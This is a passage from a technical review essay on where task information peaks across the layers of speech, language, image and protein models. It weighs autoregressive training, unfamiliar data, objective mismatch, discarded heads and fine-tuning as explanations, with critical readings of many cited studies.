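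Huo and Dunbar's contrastive model also drew its distractors from the same recording, but its speaker information was much like that of the model with HuBERT's usual loss. Their targets may explain this. MFCCs are designed to separate the content of speech from the speaker's voice, so clusters of them should contain relatively little information about the speaker, and the voice would be of limited use under either loss. If so, the effect of the loss depends on the targets, which is another interaction, and the small effect that Huo and Dunbar found may not carry over to targets that contain more speaker information.

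The architecture can also affect the layer profile through the training targets. In HuBERT's second stage, the labels come from layer 6 of an earlier network, and a different kind of block may put different information in that layer. If Lin and colleagues took the second-stage targets for Mamba and the transformer from first-stage models of the same type, as their description suggests, then the two architectures shared a training recipe but had different targets. Some of the difference in their profiles could then come from the labels. Training both architectures on a single fixed set of labels, as Huo and Dunbar did for their two losses, would separate the two effects.

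## Autoregression, output heads and data mismatch as rival explanations

The speech experiments suggest that a model's top layers come to resemble what it is trained to predict. In work on text and image models, researchers disagree more specifically about why the last layer is often not the best for a new task. Some attribute this to autoregressive training, others to a mismatch between the pre-training data and the new data. Network design complicates both explanations, because autoregressive models usually use causal attention and because researchers often discard part of a network before studying its layers.

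### The case for autoregressive training

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 text-embedding tasks, which use a model's vectors to classify texts, group them by topic, rank them or judge how similar two sentences are. The models included the GPT-type transformers Pythia and Llama 3, as well as BERT and Mamba. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

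To explain this, they measured how widely the token vectors of a single text spread out at each layer. Let Z be the matrix of these vectors, and let p₁, p₂, … be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ divided by their sum, so that each p is one direction's share of the total. Then

prompt entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy is 1.39 if four directions have equal shares, and 0.17 if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. It dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers, stayed high throughout BERT, and was fairly flat in Mamba. Skean and colleagues think an autoregressive objective leads a model to discard unneeded detail in its middle layers, which would make those layers good summaries of the text.

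Skean and colleagues then tested five image models on ImageNet. ViT learns from labelled photographs, DINOv2 learns to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, BEiT and MAE reconstruct hidden patches, and AIM predicts the next patch from the earlier ones. In the first four, accuracy rose through to the last layers. AIM, the only autoregressive model, was most accurate in its middle layers and had a dip in entropy like Pythia's. They concluded that autoregressive training drives this pattern, whether a model works with text or images.

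Their own text results don't fit this conclusion very well. They report that intermediate layers have the advantage in all the architectures they tested, including BERT, which learned by masked prediction. BERT also lacks the dip in entropy, so a network doesn't need the dip for its intermediate layers to do best. Mamba is autoregressive and has the advantage without a strong dip. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, mention that intermediate layers also do best in iGPT and Toto, which are autoregressive models of images and video, and in networks trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, a task that is not autoregressive.

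Low entropy does not show that a layer has discarded anything, either. In the example above, the three directions with 1% each could still hold the topic of the text, and a probe could scale them up. The dip also seems to come partly from the residual connections, which are part of the architecture, and not only from the objective. Skean and colleagues took measurements inside each layer and found only mild compression in the outputs of the attention and feedforward parts, but a marked drop after those outputs were added to the residual stream.

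### Familiar and unfamiliar images

In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (March 2026), Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues challenged the evidence from images. They pointed out that the pre-training data of ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE had included ImageNet, so Skean and colleagues had tested these models only on pictures like those in their training data. They probed each layer of an 86-million-parameter ViT, pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, on 11 other datasets. The last layers still did well on photographs of flowers, but on small pictures with added noise, accuracy peaked in the intermediate layers and then fell. ViT is not autoregressive, so this result contradicts the claim that an image model needs autoregressive training to have a weak last layer.

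They had no direct measure of how unfamiliar each dataset was, so they ranked the datasets by the ViT's accuracy on them after fine-tuning. When Odonnat and colleagues repeated the experiment in November, these accuracies were 99.2% for flowers, 99.0% for CIFAR-10, 97.2% for a low-contrast version of CIFAR-10 and 89.6% for a version with speckle noise. This ranking mixes unfamiliarity with difficulty. Noise destroys detail, so the noisy pictures would probably be harder to classify even for a network trained on millions of them.

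The most informative comparison is between the low-contrast and noisy versions of CIFAR-10. Both have the same ten labels and 8,000 training pictures each, but the late layers did worse on the noisy version. Neither the task nor the amount of data can explain that difference, so it must come from the pictures.

The March study also used fine-tuning as a control. After the ViT was fine-tuned on a dataset, accuracy rose steadily to the last layer, which the researchers took to be the pattern for familiar data. But, as in the speech models, fine-tuning makes the last layer best almost by construction, whether or not the pictures were already familiar. A better control would continue ViT's original training on noisy versions of the same photographs, then probe it on noisy CIFAR-10. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the late decline should shrink even though the network has never trained on CIFAR-10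 labels.

AIM's mid-depth peak is still unexplained. Unfamiliar data could account for it only if ImageNet was new to AIM, and the March study does not discuss whether it was. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024), which introduced AIM, includes experiments with a 600-million-parameter version that the researchers both pre-trained and evaluated on ImageNet. A layer profile of that version would test the two explanations directly. It should peak in the middle if autoregression is responsible and at the end if unfamiliar data are.

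### Do gains rise with unfamiliarity?

The November study is the one that compared eight places in each layer. It used over 144,000 probes in all, including those on nine language models. For each image model and dataset, Odonnat and colleagues computed

gain = accuracy of the best reading − accuracy of the last layer's residual stream

where the best reading could come from any layer and any of those places. They defined a dataset's transfer difficulty as the average error rate of the last layer's residual stream across the models. The gain rose with transfer difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.87 over 18 datasets.

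Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because both quantities depend on the last layer's accuracy. A model that is right 99.6% of the time cannot gain more than 0.4 percentage points. If the best reading always corrected a tenth of the last layer's errors, the gain would correlate perfectly with difficulty, even if the last layer had no special weakness on unfamiliar pictures.

The table therefore shows what share of the last layer's errors the best reading removes, based on the published accuracies for the four models with 307 million parameters. It divides the datasets into the nine with the lowest transfer difficulty and the nine with the highest. For each group, I divided the total gain by the last layer's total error.

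| Model | Average gain in points: easier / harder datasets | Share of errors removed: easier / harder datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 3.5 / 5.2 | 23% / 10% |
| DINOv2 | 0.9 / 3.9 | 13% / 11% |
| DINOv3 | 0.4 / 3.0 | 6% / 9% |
| AIMv2 | 0.6 / 3.0 | 9% / 9% |

Every model gains more points on the harder datasets, but the share of errors removed is clearly larger there only for DINOv3. For ViT, it is less than half the share on the easier datasets. The shares for the harder datasets are lowered by one dataset of microscope images, on which all four models were right only 2% to 5% of the time. Without it, the shares are between 10% and 13%, but there is still no consistent trend. The correlation of 0.87 is therefore weaker evidence for the effect of unfamiliar data than it appears.

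The gain also doesn't measure the effect of depth alone. Choosing the best layer while still reading the residual stream recovered only 32% of the gain on average. The researchers got better evidence about depth by training probes on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and testing them on corrupted ones. The best layer got lower as the corruption got worse. But the mismatch here is between the probe's training and test pictures. Lower layers may do better because their features change less when noise is added, whatever the network saw in pre-training.

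Comparing model families counts against the autoregressive explanation. AIMv2 is autoregressive, so under that explanation its last layer should have the most room for improvement. But the best reading reduced errors by 15.7% in ViT, 12.1% in DINOv2, 10.8% in AIMv2 and 7.6% in DINOv3. The reduction was smaller in families with more pre-training, which ranged from about 0.25 trillion image tokens for ViT to 3.9 trillion for DINOv3. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that a model with more pre-training has seen more pictures like the new ones. The four families also differ in architecture, objective and data quality, so the comparison cannot establish this, and the researchers describe their findings as observational.

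Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Their probe reads all the layers of an image model and learns how much weight to give each. On 20 datasets, it was on average 5.54 points more accurate than a standard probe on the last layer. The improvement was largest for tasks unlike the pre-training data. The probe relied more on late layers for everyday photographs and more on intermediate layers for specialised images. However, satellite and medical images differ from everyday photographs both in how they look and in what the model has to recognise, such as texture instead of objects, and the improvement could come from either difference.

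Unfamiliar data is a less convincing explanation for language models. In the November study, intermediate readings beat the last layer's residual stream in all nine language models. The tasks included sorting encyclopaedia entries and news articles, which these models had probably seen in large quantities. Odonnat and colleagues limit their claim about transfer difficulty to image models.

### The place within a layer

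Across the nine language models in the November study, reading the residual stream 60% of the way up instead of at the last layer improved accuracy by only 0.5 points on average, and it reduced accuracy by 1.1 points in the smallest Llama model. Reading the normalised vector that enters the feedforward block at the same depth improved accuracy by 2.4 points on average. Much of the apparent advantage of intermediate layers therefore shows up only when researchers also change which vector they read.

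Image models can give misleading profiles for the same reason. In the March study of the 86-million-parameter ViT, the output of the non-linear function inside the feedforward part gave the highest accuracy on seven of the 11 datasets. But on the least familiar pictures, its accuracy fell sharply in the last layers, while accuracy from the residual stream fell more gently. Two researchers could therefore report a steep late decline or a mild one for the same network and pictures, depending on which output they measured.

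The feedforward reading has more dimensions than the residual stream, often four times as many, which gives a probe more to work with. But width doesn't fully explain its success, because in the November study the equally wide vector just before the non-linear function generally did worse than the residual stream when both came from the last layer.

### Causal attention and the autoregressive objective

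Autoregressive transformers almost always use causal attention, which excludes later tokens, because a model that could see the next token would simply copy it. One of the four possible combinations of attention and objective is therefore useless for ordinary training:

| Objective | Causal attention | Attention in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | Pythia, Llama 3, AIM | Useless, because the model can copy the answer |
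| Recover hidden tokens | Possible, but unusual | BERT |

Comparing Pythia with BERT therefore changes both factors at once, as did using a next-word model in Voita and colleagues' experiment. Using Mamba does not solve the problem, because it also processes text strictly from left to right.

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced Ettin, a set of matched encoders and decoders with between 17 million and 1 billion parameters. The encoders use bidirectional attention and masked-token prediction, like BERT, while the decoders use causal attention and next-token prediction, like Pythia. The matching removes many of the differences that make Pythia and BERT hard to compare. But attention and objective still change together within each pair, so comparing the two models can't show which of these factors matters.

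Ettin also includes decoders trained further with a masked objective. At the smallest size, this raised the decoder's score on one measure from 29.1 to 31.0, about level with the matching encoder's 30.9. On another measure, the score rose only from 77.6 to 77.7, while the encoder scored 79.5. The original training can therefore have a lasting effect on some abilities and not on others. These scores are for complete models, not individual layers, so a natural next step would be to probe every layer of the Ettin models.

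The AIM experiments come closer to separating the two factors. With prefix attention, the patches at the start of an image can all attend to each other, and the model predicts only the remaining patches. The objective is still autoregressive, but part of the attention is bidirectional. Models trained with causal attention performed well on new tasks only if they kept causal attention. Models trained with prefix attention performed well with either causal or bidirectional attention, and best with bidirectional. The form of attention therefore affects how useful an autoregressive model's representations are. But this experiment, too, compared overall performance rather than individual layers.

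Skean and colleagues examined prompt entropy in two versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had converted to bidirectional attention and then trained to produce better text embeddings. The version trained without labels had higher prompt entropy than the original, while the version with an additional stage of supervised training had lower entropy. Since both versions use bidirectional attention, the direction of attention alone cannot determine the entropy. None of these experiments changes only the direction of attention and then measures where task information peaks, so the influence of causal attention on the layer profile is still unknown.

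### Heads and decoders that researchers discard

Researchers partly choose which layer counts as the last one. Many image models are trained with a few extra layers on top, called a projector, which researchers discard afterwards. *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) reports that removing the projector can raise accuracy on ImageNet by more than 30 percentage points.

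The reason is probably the loss applied to the projector's output. A typical objective trains the network to give the same output for two altered versions of a picture, which may differ in colour. The projector's output should then contain little information about colour, which makes it a poor basis for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. The layers below the projector can still keep that information. Bordes and colleagues found it "a little vexing" that the layer trained directly for the objective is not the best one to use.

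A masked autoencoder, such as MAE, has an encoder that processes the visible patches of an image and a separate decoder that uses the encoder's output to reconstruct the hidden ones. Researchers discard the decoder after pretraining. Suppose the encoder has 12 layers, the decoder has eight, and information about the object in the image peaks at layer 12. That peak is 60% of the way through the full network, but it is at the last layer once the decoder is removed, even though the training objective and the encoder's weights haven't changed.

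This makes the comparison of image models by Skean and colleagues less fair than it looks. MAE and DINOv2 were tested without the part of the network closest to their objectives, whereas a model like Pythia normally loses only a linear map. MAE's rising profile therefore doesn't show that learning to reconstruct patches leaves the late layers suitable for other tasks, because the specialised layers may have been in the decoder. BEiT fits this explanation less well, because its profile also rose even though it has a simple output layer instead of a decoder.

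AIMv2 complicates the comparison with AIM for the same reason. It was trained with a separate decoder, which the November study left out. If most of the specialisation for predicting patches and words happened in that decoder, AIMv2's moderate gain is weak evidence on whether autoregressive training makes late layers less useful. The objective may determine what the late layers specialise in, but whether researchers keep those layers depends on the architecture.

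Fine-tuning seems to make it matter less where the specialisation sits. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) found that adding layers to the encoder or decoder of a masked autoencoder reduced reconstruction error, but lower error did not always improve linear-probe performance. A single-layer decoder was enough for high accuracy after fine-tuning. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), which introduced the method, likewise reports that linear-probe and fine-tuned accuracy are largely uncorrelated.

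### Protein models

Protein language models provide another test, because researchers have trained them with both masked and autoregressive objectives. These models treat a protein as text, with amino acids (also called residues) as the letters. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (Joeres, Senatorov et al., 2026) probed every layer of 13 such models on 15 tasks. With linear probes, the last layer performed best in only 21% of the 186 model-task combinations tested.

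The result is nearly the opposite of what the autoregressive explanation predicts. The nine masked models, which process the protein in both directions, typically lost accuracy in their deepest layers. Three of the four autoregressive models had a smaller decline, and the fourth behaved much like the masked models. Four models is a small sample, but it provides no evidence that autoregressive training causes the decline.

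Joeres and colleagues instead argue that the best layer depends on how closely a task resembles the pre-training objective, masked prediction, which works on one residue at a time. Accuracy rose through almost all the layers on tasks that also concern single residues, such as deciding whether a residue belongs to a helix. It usually peaked earlier on whole-protein tasks, such as predicting the temperature at which a protein loses its shape.

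They checked this by probing for the pre-training objective. Predictions of the masked or next amino acid improved at almost every layer, so the late layers were still getting better at the pre-training task while getting worse at many new ones. The researchers also fine-tuned one model, the 150-million-parameter ESM-2, on six whole-protein tasks. Its accuracy on each task then generally rose from layer to layer, but its layers became worse at predicting masked amino acids. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) also found that task information generally increased with depth in fully fine-tuned models.

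Joeres and colleagues found that a probe trained to predict the measured effects of mutations did best in relatively shallow layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) predicted such effects without training on them, and performance generally improved with depth, though with diminishing returns in the larger models. Joeres and colleagues point out that methods of this kind use the pre-training objective, because they score a mutation by how probable the mutated protein is under the model. The best depth may therefore depend on how closely the task matches that objective. However, the two studies also used different data and models, which may contribute to the difference in results.

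Results from sentence encoders, which are transformers given additional training to produce a useful vector for a whole sentence, are consistent with this account. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) found that the last of 12 layers was far better than layers 5 to 7 at retrieving sentences with matching concepts, and that further training on this task increased the difference.

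The protein evidence has three weaknesses. First, Joeres and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the residues for whole-protein tasks but not for single-residue tasks, and averaging might favour the middle layers for reasons unrelated to the objective. Second, they had no independent measure of how similar a task is to the objective. They even suggest using the layer profile as that measure, but then it would be circular to explain the profile by similarity. Billa's distance between the gradients of two objectives would avoid this problem. Third, the whole-protein tasks all seem about equally unlike masked prediction, yet their profiles differ, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot explain why.

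Joeres and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar data could be the explanation, with mixed results. For proteins with little resemblance to any in a large public database, the models' predictions of missing or next amino acids improved much less in the deep layers than for familiar proteins, as expected if unfamiliar data affects deep layers most. But the models predicted the activity of one set of artificial enzymes about as well as that of their natural counterparts. For another set, the predictions were weak at every layer. They concluded that closeness to the pre-training data is not the main factor, although the first result suggests it has some effect.

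### What each explanation predicts for the same network

The explanations are easiest to compare when the network stays the same and only the test changes. One can test the 86-million-parameter ViT on the low-contrast and noisy versions of CIFAR-10, which have identical labels, and ESM-2 on single-residue and whole-protein tasks that use the same set of proteins. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation if it were the only one.

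| Explanation | ViT: low-contrast and noisy pictures | ESM-2: single-residue and whole-protein tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive training or causal attention | Last layer best for both. Failed | Last layer best for both. Failed |
| Unfamiliar data | Late layers worse for noisy pictures. Held | Same profile for both. Failed |
| Task unlike the objective | Same profile for both. Failed | Late layers better for single residues. Held |
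| Discarded head or decoder | Same profile for both. Failed | Same profile for both. Failed |

Neither network is autoregressive or has causal attention, so a weak last layer doesn't require either feature. These features might still contribute to one in models such as AIM and Pythia. A discarded decoder can shift the peak for every task at once, but it can't explain why the same network has different profiles for different tests.

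Unfamiliar data and a mismatch between the test task and the training objective each explain one result but not the other, which suggests that both matter. The task mismatch also offers a simple explanation for the language models, since predicting the next word has little to do with sorting reviews by sentiment. It can explain AIM too, which was trained to predict image patches but tested on naming objects. ViT was trained on labelled photographs, so naming objects in other photographs is close to its original task, and its late layers may fail mainly when the pictures are unfamiliar.

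## Fine-tuning that keeps the pre-training objective: large language models

If a network's last layers specialise in its training objective, fine-tuning that keeps the objective should leave the layer profile largely intact. Instruction tuning comes close to testing this. It trains a language model on example conversations to turn it into an assistant, but the model still learns to predict the next token and keeps its original output head.

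If a layerwise profile survives fine-tuning, that would not by itself show that the objective produced it, because the architecture also stays the same and a short or gentle training run might leave any profile unchanged. The evidence is stronger if a different objective, with about as much training, does change the profile.

### What instruction tuning still changes

The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as standard language modelling on pairs of prompts and responses. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss given in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) amounts to

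loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

The sum covers only the response tokens, whereas the pre-training loss covers every token. If the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the response is "Paris", the loss covers "Paris" but not the question.

This matters most for the last layer. In a GPT-type transformer, the last layer's output at a given token goes only to the head, because later tokens can attend only to what lower layers produced. If the loss excludes the prediction at that token, that output gets no gradient. SFT therefore doesn't directly train the last layer's output on the prompt, except at the prompt's final token, which has to predict the start of the response. A study that averages last-layer vectors over a prompt mostly measures side effects of training at other tokens, much as probes of wav2vec 2.0 usually read frames that its loss never scored.

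Fine-tuning also changes the text, from web pages and books to conversations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that a change of text can leave a detectable trace in a network's middle layers. One model in the study learned false facts about baking from synthetic documents. On the first few tokens of unrelated web text, the average difference between its middle-layer vectors before and after fine-tuning pointed to words such as "culinary". Mixing pre-training text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed such traces. The paper warns that training on one narrow subject may be a poor stand-in for ordinary chat training.

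SFT usually uses far less text and a lower learning rate than pre-training. In the counting experiments by Jain and colleagues, a low learning rate left the old ability functional but masked by the new one, while a higher rate did more damage. Some of what survives instruction tuning may survive only because the training used little text and a low learning rate.

### The OLMo2 models before and after

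*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2, a family of open language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest OLMo2, which has 64 layers, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two versions' average vectors was below 1 for most of the network and passed 12 in the last five layers. The overall size of the representations also rose steeply near the output, which probably explains part of the increase in distance.

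The prediction holds for layer profiles that describe each version separately. Zhao and colleagues found that these profiles were nearly the same for the two versions. In both, for example, effective rank (roughly the number of directions over which the vectors spread) was high through the middle layers and collapsed over the last fifth.

It holds less well for intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe how a model's sentence vectors vary. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and estimated this number at different depths. SFT barely changed it in the lower half of the network but clearly raised it from about 60% of the way up through to the output. The two results are compatible, because a few strong directions can dominate effective rank. Harada and colleagues also used the training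 data as test inputs, which may exaggerate the change, since the BERT models of Merchant and colleagues changed most on examples from the tasks they were fine-tuned on.

SFT alone may not have produced the differences in OLMo2. Zhao and colleagues list the Instruct models as trained only with SFT, but *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes the 7B Instruct model as the last of four public checkpoints, after SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. If the comparison used Instruct models, it covers all three stages. This may not matter much, because in *Decodable In-Context State* a probe's accuracy at detecting information given earlier in the prompt rose from 79% to 95% at the SFT stage and then levelled off.

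### Next-token accuracy and weight change by layer

Zhao and colleagues also used the output of each layer to predict the next token directly. In the 32B model, accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers. It then rose above 60% on the text of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before falling to 52% at the final layer. This drop is odd because the model's actual predictions come from the final layer. Zhao and colleagues do not explain it.

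The late rise would be there without any fine-tuning, because next-token prediction is the pre-training task and a base model also has to do it from its last layer. The researchers interpret the rise as the emergence of the ability to adapt to tasks, but it shows where the pre-training objective becomes readable.

To find which layers training changes most, they fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset and measured how far the attention weights moved. In the 13B model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. They suggest that the training signal weakens as it passes back to the earlier layers, but optimisers such as Adam largely compensate for small gradients. They also did not measure changes in the feedforward weights.

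The size of a weight change does not reliably predict how much a layer's output changes. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) compared two SFT runs on the same 28-layer model. One run changed the weights by 0.60% and the vectors for the prompts by 28%, while the other changed the weights by 0.51% and the vectors by 87%.

In experiments by Harada and colleagues, weight change also grew towards the output, but it correlated most strongly with benchmark gains about 60% of the way through the network. This correlation was across training runs, so better training data could have caused both the gains and the weight changes in the middle layers.

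### Swapping layers and tuning the middle

Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test by replacing blocks of layers in the base model with the corresponding fine-tuned ones, and the reverse. With the base head of OLMo2-13B, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003.

MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so 0.003 is some 42 questions. Suppose a swap turns 5% of the answers, or 700, from right to wrong or the reverse. If each is equally likely to go either way, the standard error of the difference is

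√700 / 14,000 ≈ 0.0019

and a gain of 0.003 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. With 1,000 questions, the sample size in some of the study's other analyses, the three differences would amount to one, two and three questions. Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern on other datasets and models, which helps a little, but differences this small cannot establish that the middle layers hold what SFT taught.

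They do support the conclusion that a fifth of the layers can come from the other version with almost no effect on MMLU, so the layers of the two versions must still work in nearly the same format. However, MMLU is a weak test of this because it mostly measures knowledge from pre-training. If the two complete models score about the same, swapping layers can transfer little improvement.

Zhao and colleagues then proposed tuning only the middle blocks. They divided each network into fifths and placed LoRA weights in some of them, keeping the number of trainable weights nearly constant. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best middle placement scored 37.5% in the 7B model, compared with 28% for LoRA on every layer. The gains were smaller in the 13B model (30% against 27%) and the 32B model (32% against 29%). Training only the bottom fifth of the 13B model gave 22%. In the 1B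 model, training only the top fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for every layer.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because they compare the best of several placements with a single baseline, and the best placement differed between models. The location of the best placement is also unclear. The main text calls the first fifth the bottom, which would put the 7B model's best fifth in the lower middle, but it describes that fifth as upper-middle. An appendix labels the first fifth as the top.

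A finer experiment with OLMo2-13B on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, is easier to interpret. Accuracy was 45.0% after tuning only the first tenth of the network, 47.7% after tuning only the fifth tenth, and 38.2% after tuning only the last, which is nearest the output. The top layers change a good deal when the whole network is tuned, but tuning them alone works badly. This makes sense if they turn the results of lower layers into words, which they could already do before tuning.

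### Which layers the model needs

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, provide better evidence that a layer profile survives fine-tuning. They tested four versions each of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, one trained on a stronger model's outputs, and one trained with reinforcement learning. In each version, they set all the attention and feedforward weights of each layer in turn to zero, so that the residual stream passed through it unchanged, and measured accuracy.

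Removing a critical layer cut accuracy on mathematics by 60% to 80%. Qwen had one critical layer, 23, and Llama had two, 15 and 18. These layers were the same in all four versions. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%, and no layer stood out in any version.

This effect is large and stable, unlike the MMLU swaps. It also suggests that the general transformer design does not fix where the critical layers are, since Qwen's is about four-fifths of the way up its 28 layers and Llama's are near the middle of 32. The profile also survived reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of scoring each token of a given text, so it does not depend on keeping the same loss. All four versions still have to write their answers one token at a time through the same kind of head, and that may be why the profile survives.

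Fine-tuning can change how a model uses its critical layers even when those layers stay the same. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. For two models with public checkpoints from each stage, the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

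Laubrock located the change by joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, and by copying internal states between checkpoints. The responsible weights were in the early layers, where Zhao and colleagues had found the smallest weight changes in OLMo2. From the middle layers upwards, copying the states at the tokens after the text transferred the change, but copying the states at the text's own tokens did not. This would be expected from a loss that scores only the response, because the model can keep its representation of the text and learn to use it differently.

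Another task gave the opposite result for accuracy. Probes classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected the answers, this time by changing weights in the middle layers. The change was not confined to the top layers in either task.

### Turning a language model into an embedding model

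An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, so that a search engine, for example, can compare a question with many documents. Researchers usually make an embedding model from a language model by removing the head, combining the last layer's vectors and training with a contrastive loss. This changes the objective but keeps almost all of the network.

*Pooling And Attention* (2024) found that, before conversion, the best layer in Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B scored 0.08 higher than the last layer on sentence similarity and 0.04 higher on retrieval. The gap depends on the prompt, though. When *ReverseEOL* (2026) tested prompts that ask the model to express a sentence in one word, the second-to-last layer was the best or close to it. Such a prompt makes the next token a summary of the sentence, so the pre-training objective nearly matches the task.

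Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, measured the contrastive loss at every layer of four language models before converting them into text encoders. The loss fell until layers 5 to 10, rose around layer 15, fell again until layers 22 to 25 and rose towards the output. They then removed the top layers of each model, cutting at various depths, and trained the remaining layers for 1,000 steps with LoRA.

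Cutting up to 30% of the layers made almost no difference to the trained model, and cutting 80% lowered the best model's score from 64.9 to 59.8. Before training, the complete models had a worse loss at the output than a few layers below, but after training they did about as well as the shortened ones. Evidently, even 1,000 steps of gentle training can repair weak top layers when doing so lowers the loss.

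Each shortened model is a separate network with its own last layer next to the loss, so their scores do not show how performance varies across the layers of one converted model. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) comes closer to showing this by testing layers of finished embedding models that match questions with images of documents. In jina-embeddings-v4, the last layer beat every other tested layer by more than 2.5 points. The best layer was 28 of 36 in one Qwen3-VL embedding model and 20 of 28 in a smaller one. The smaller model's scores over 24 tasks varied by less than 0.8 points between layers 4 and 28.

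These differences understate the effect of depth, because the test changed only the layer that supplied vectors for individual tokens and always took the vector for the whole document from the last layer. Jina-embeddings-v4 was trained to produce such token vectors at its last layer, which probably explains why that layer did best. Conversion can make the last layer the best one for the output that the new loss trains, but not for every kind of output.

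Contrastive training can also make different models' representations more similar. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) took pairs of language models, one of which had received extra reinforcement learning, and converted both into embedding models. CKA between the two models rose during conversion, mostly in the first 200 of 781 steps. In each of four pairs, the two models' embedding scores on a multilingual benchmark differed by 0.2 points or less.

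### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Chan and colleagues found that SFT changed a model's layers more than reinforcement learning (RL) did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if staying close to the pre-training objective protected them. They used CKA to compare each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the same layer of a model made from it by SFT, and then to compare the SFT model in the same way with a version of it that had undergone prolonged RL. CKA dropped under SFT and stayed high under RL.

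They also listed each token's 50 nearest neighbours among the other tokens' vectors, before and after training. Averaged over the layers, the overlap between the two lists (the number of tokens on both divided by the number on either) was 0.13 for SFT and 0.58 for RL. That corresponds to roughly 12 of the 50 neighbours being shared for SFT and 37 for RL.

The comparison is uneven because the two kinds of training began from different models and the SFT was unusually heavy. The SFT taught a small model to imitate the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, call it the most aggressive distillation among the 12 post-training sequences they examined.

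RL also tends to change the weights much less than SFT. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), the average size of the weight change was about 0.03 for RL and 7.4 for SFT. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL left 68.5% to 96% of parameters unchanged, at similar rates in all layers, while SFT left 6% to 15% unchanged. RL trains on text the model wrote itself, so the text distribution also shifts less. A fair comparison of the objectives would start from the same model and match the size of the updates.

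Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, studied where SFT and RL act in three families of models that answer questions about images. Both SFT and the RL that followed it changed the weights most in the middle third of the network, rather than at the top. The RL changes in the middle and late layers were concentrated in fewer directions. Freezing either the middle or the late third during RL removed most of its benefit, while freezing the early third had a much weaker effect.

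### What the last layer of a generative model has to hold

The claim that the final layer carries most of the task information fits a generative model only when the answer is the next token. If the model must reply "positive" or "negative" to a film review, its final-layer vector has to encode that word. If it must solve a mathematics problem in twenty lines, the final-layer vector at each step only has to rank the possible next tokens. Information about the rest of the solution can stay in lower layers and at earlier tokens, where attention can reach it. A fine-tuned classifier such as BERT is different because its head must get the whole answer from the final layer at once.

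As predicted, fine-tuning preserves which layers matter for mathematics, and it approximately preserves the overall geometry of OLMo2. The prediction has not been tested well for probing profiles, which show how easily a probe can read particular information at each depth. Survival is also weak evidence that the objective sets the profile, because the critical layers survived RL, which changes the objective, and because heavy SFT rearranged a small model's representations despite keeping the same loss. In Billa's runs, SimCSE changed GPT-type models more than continued next-token prediction did. This fits that idea better, but Billa measured how much the layers changed, not what information they held. A decisive experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same text, one with next-token prediction and one with a contrastive loss, match the size of the weight changes, and probe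 every layer of both.
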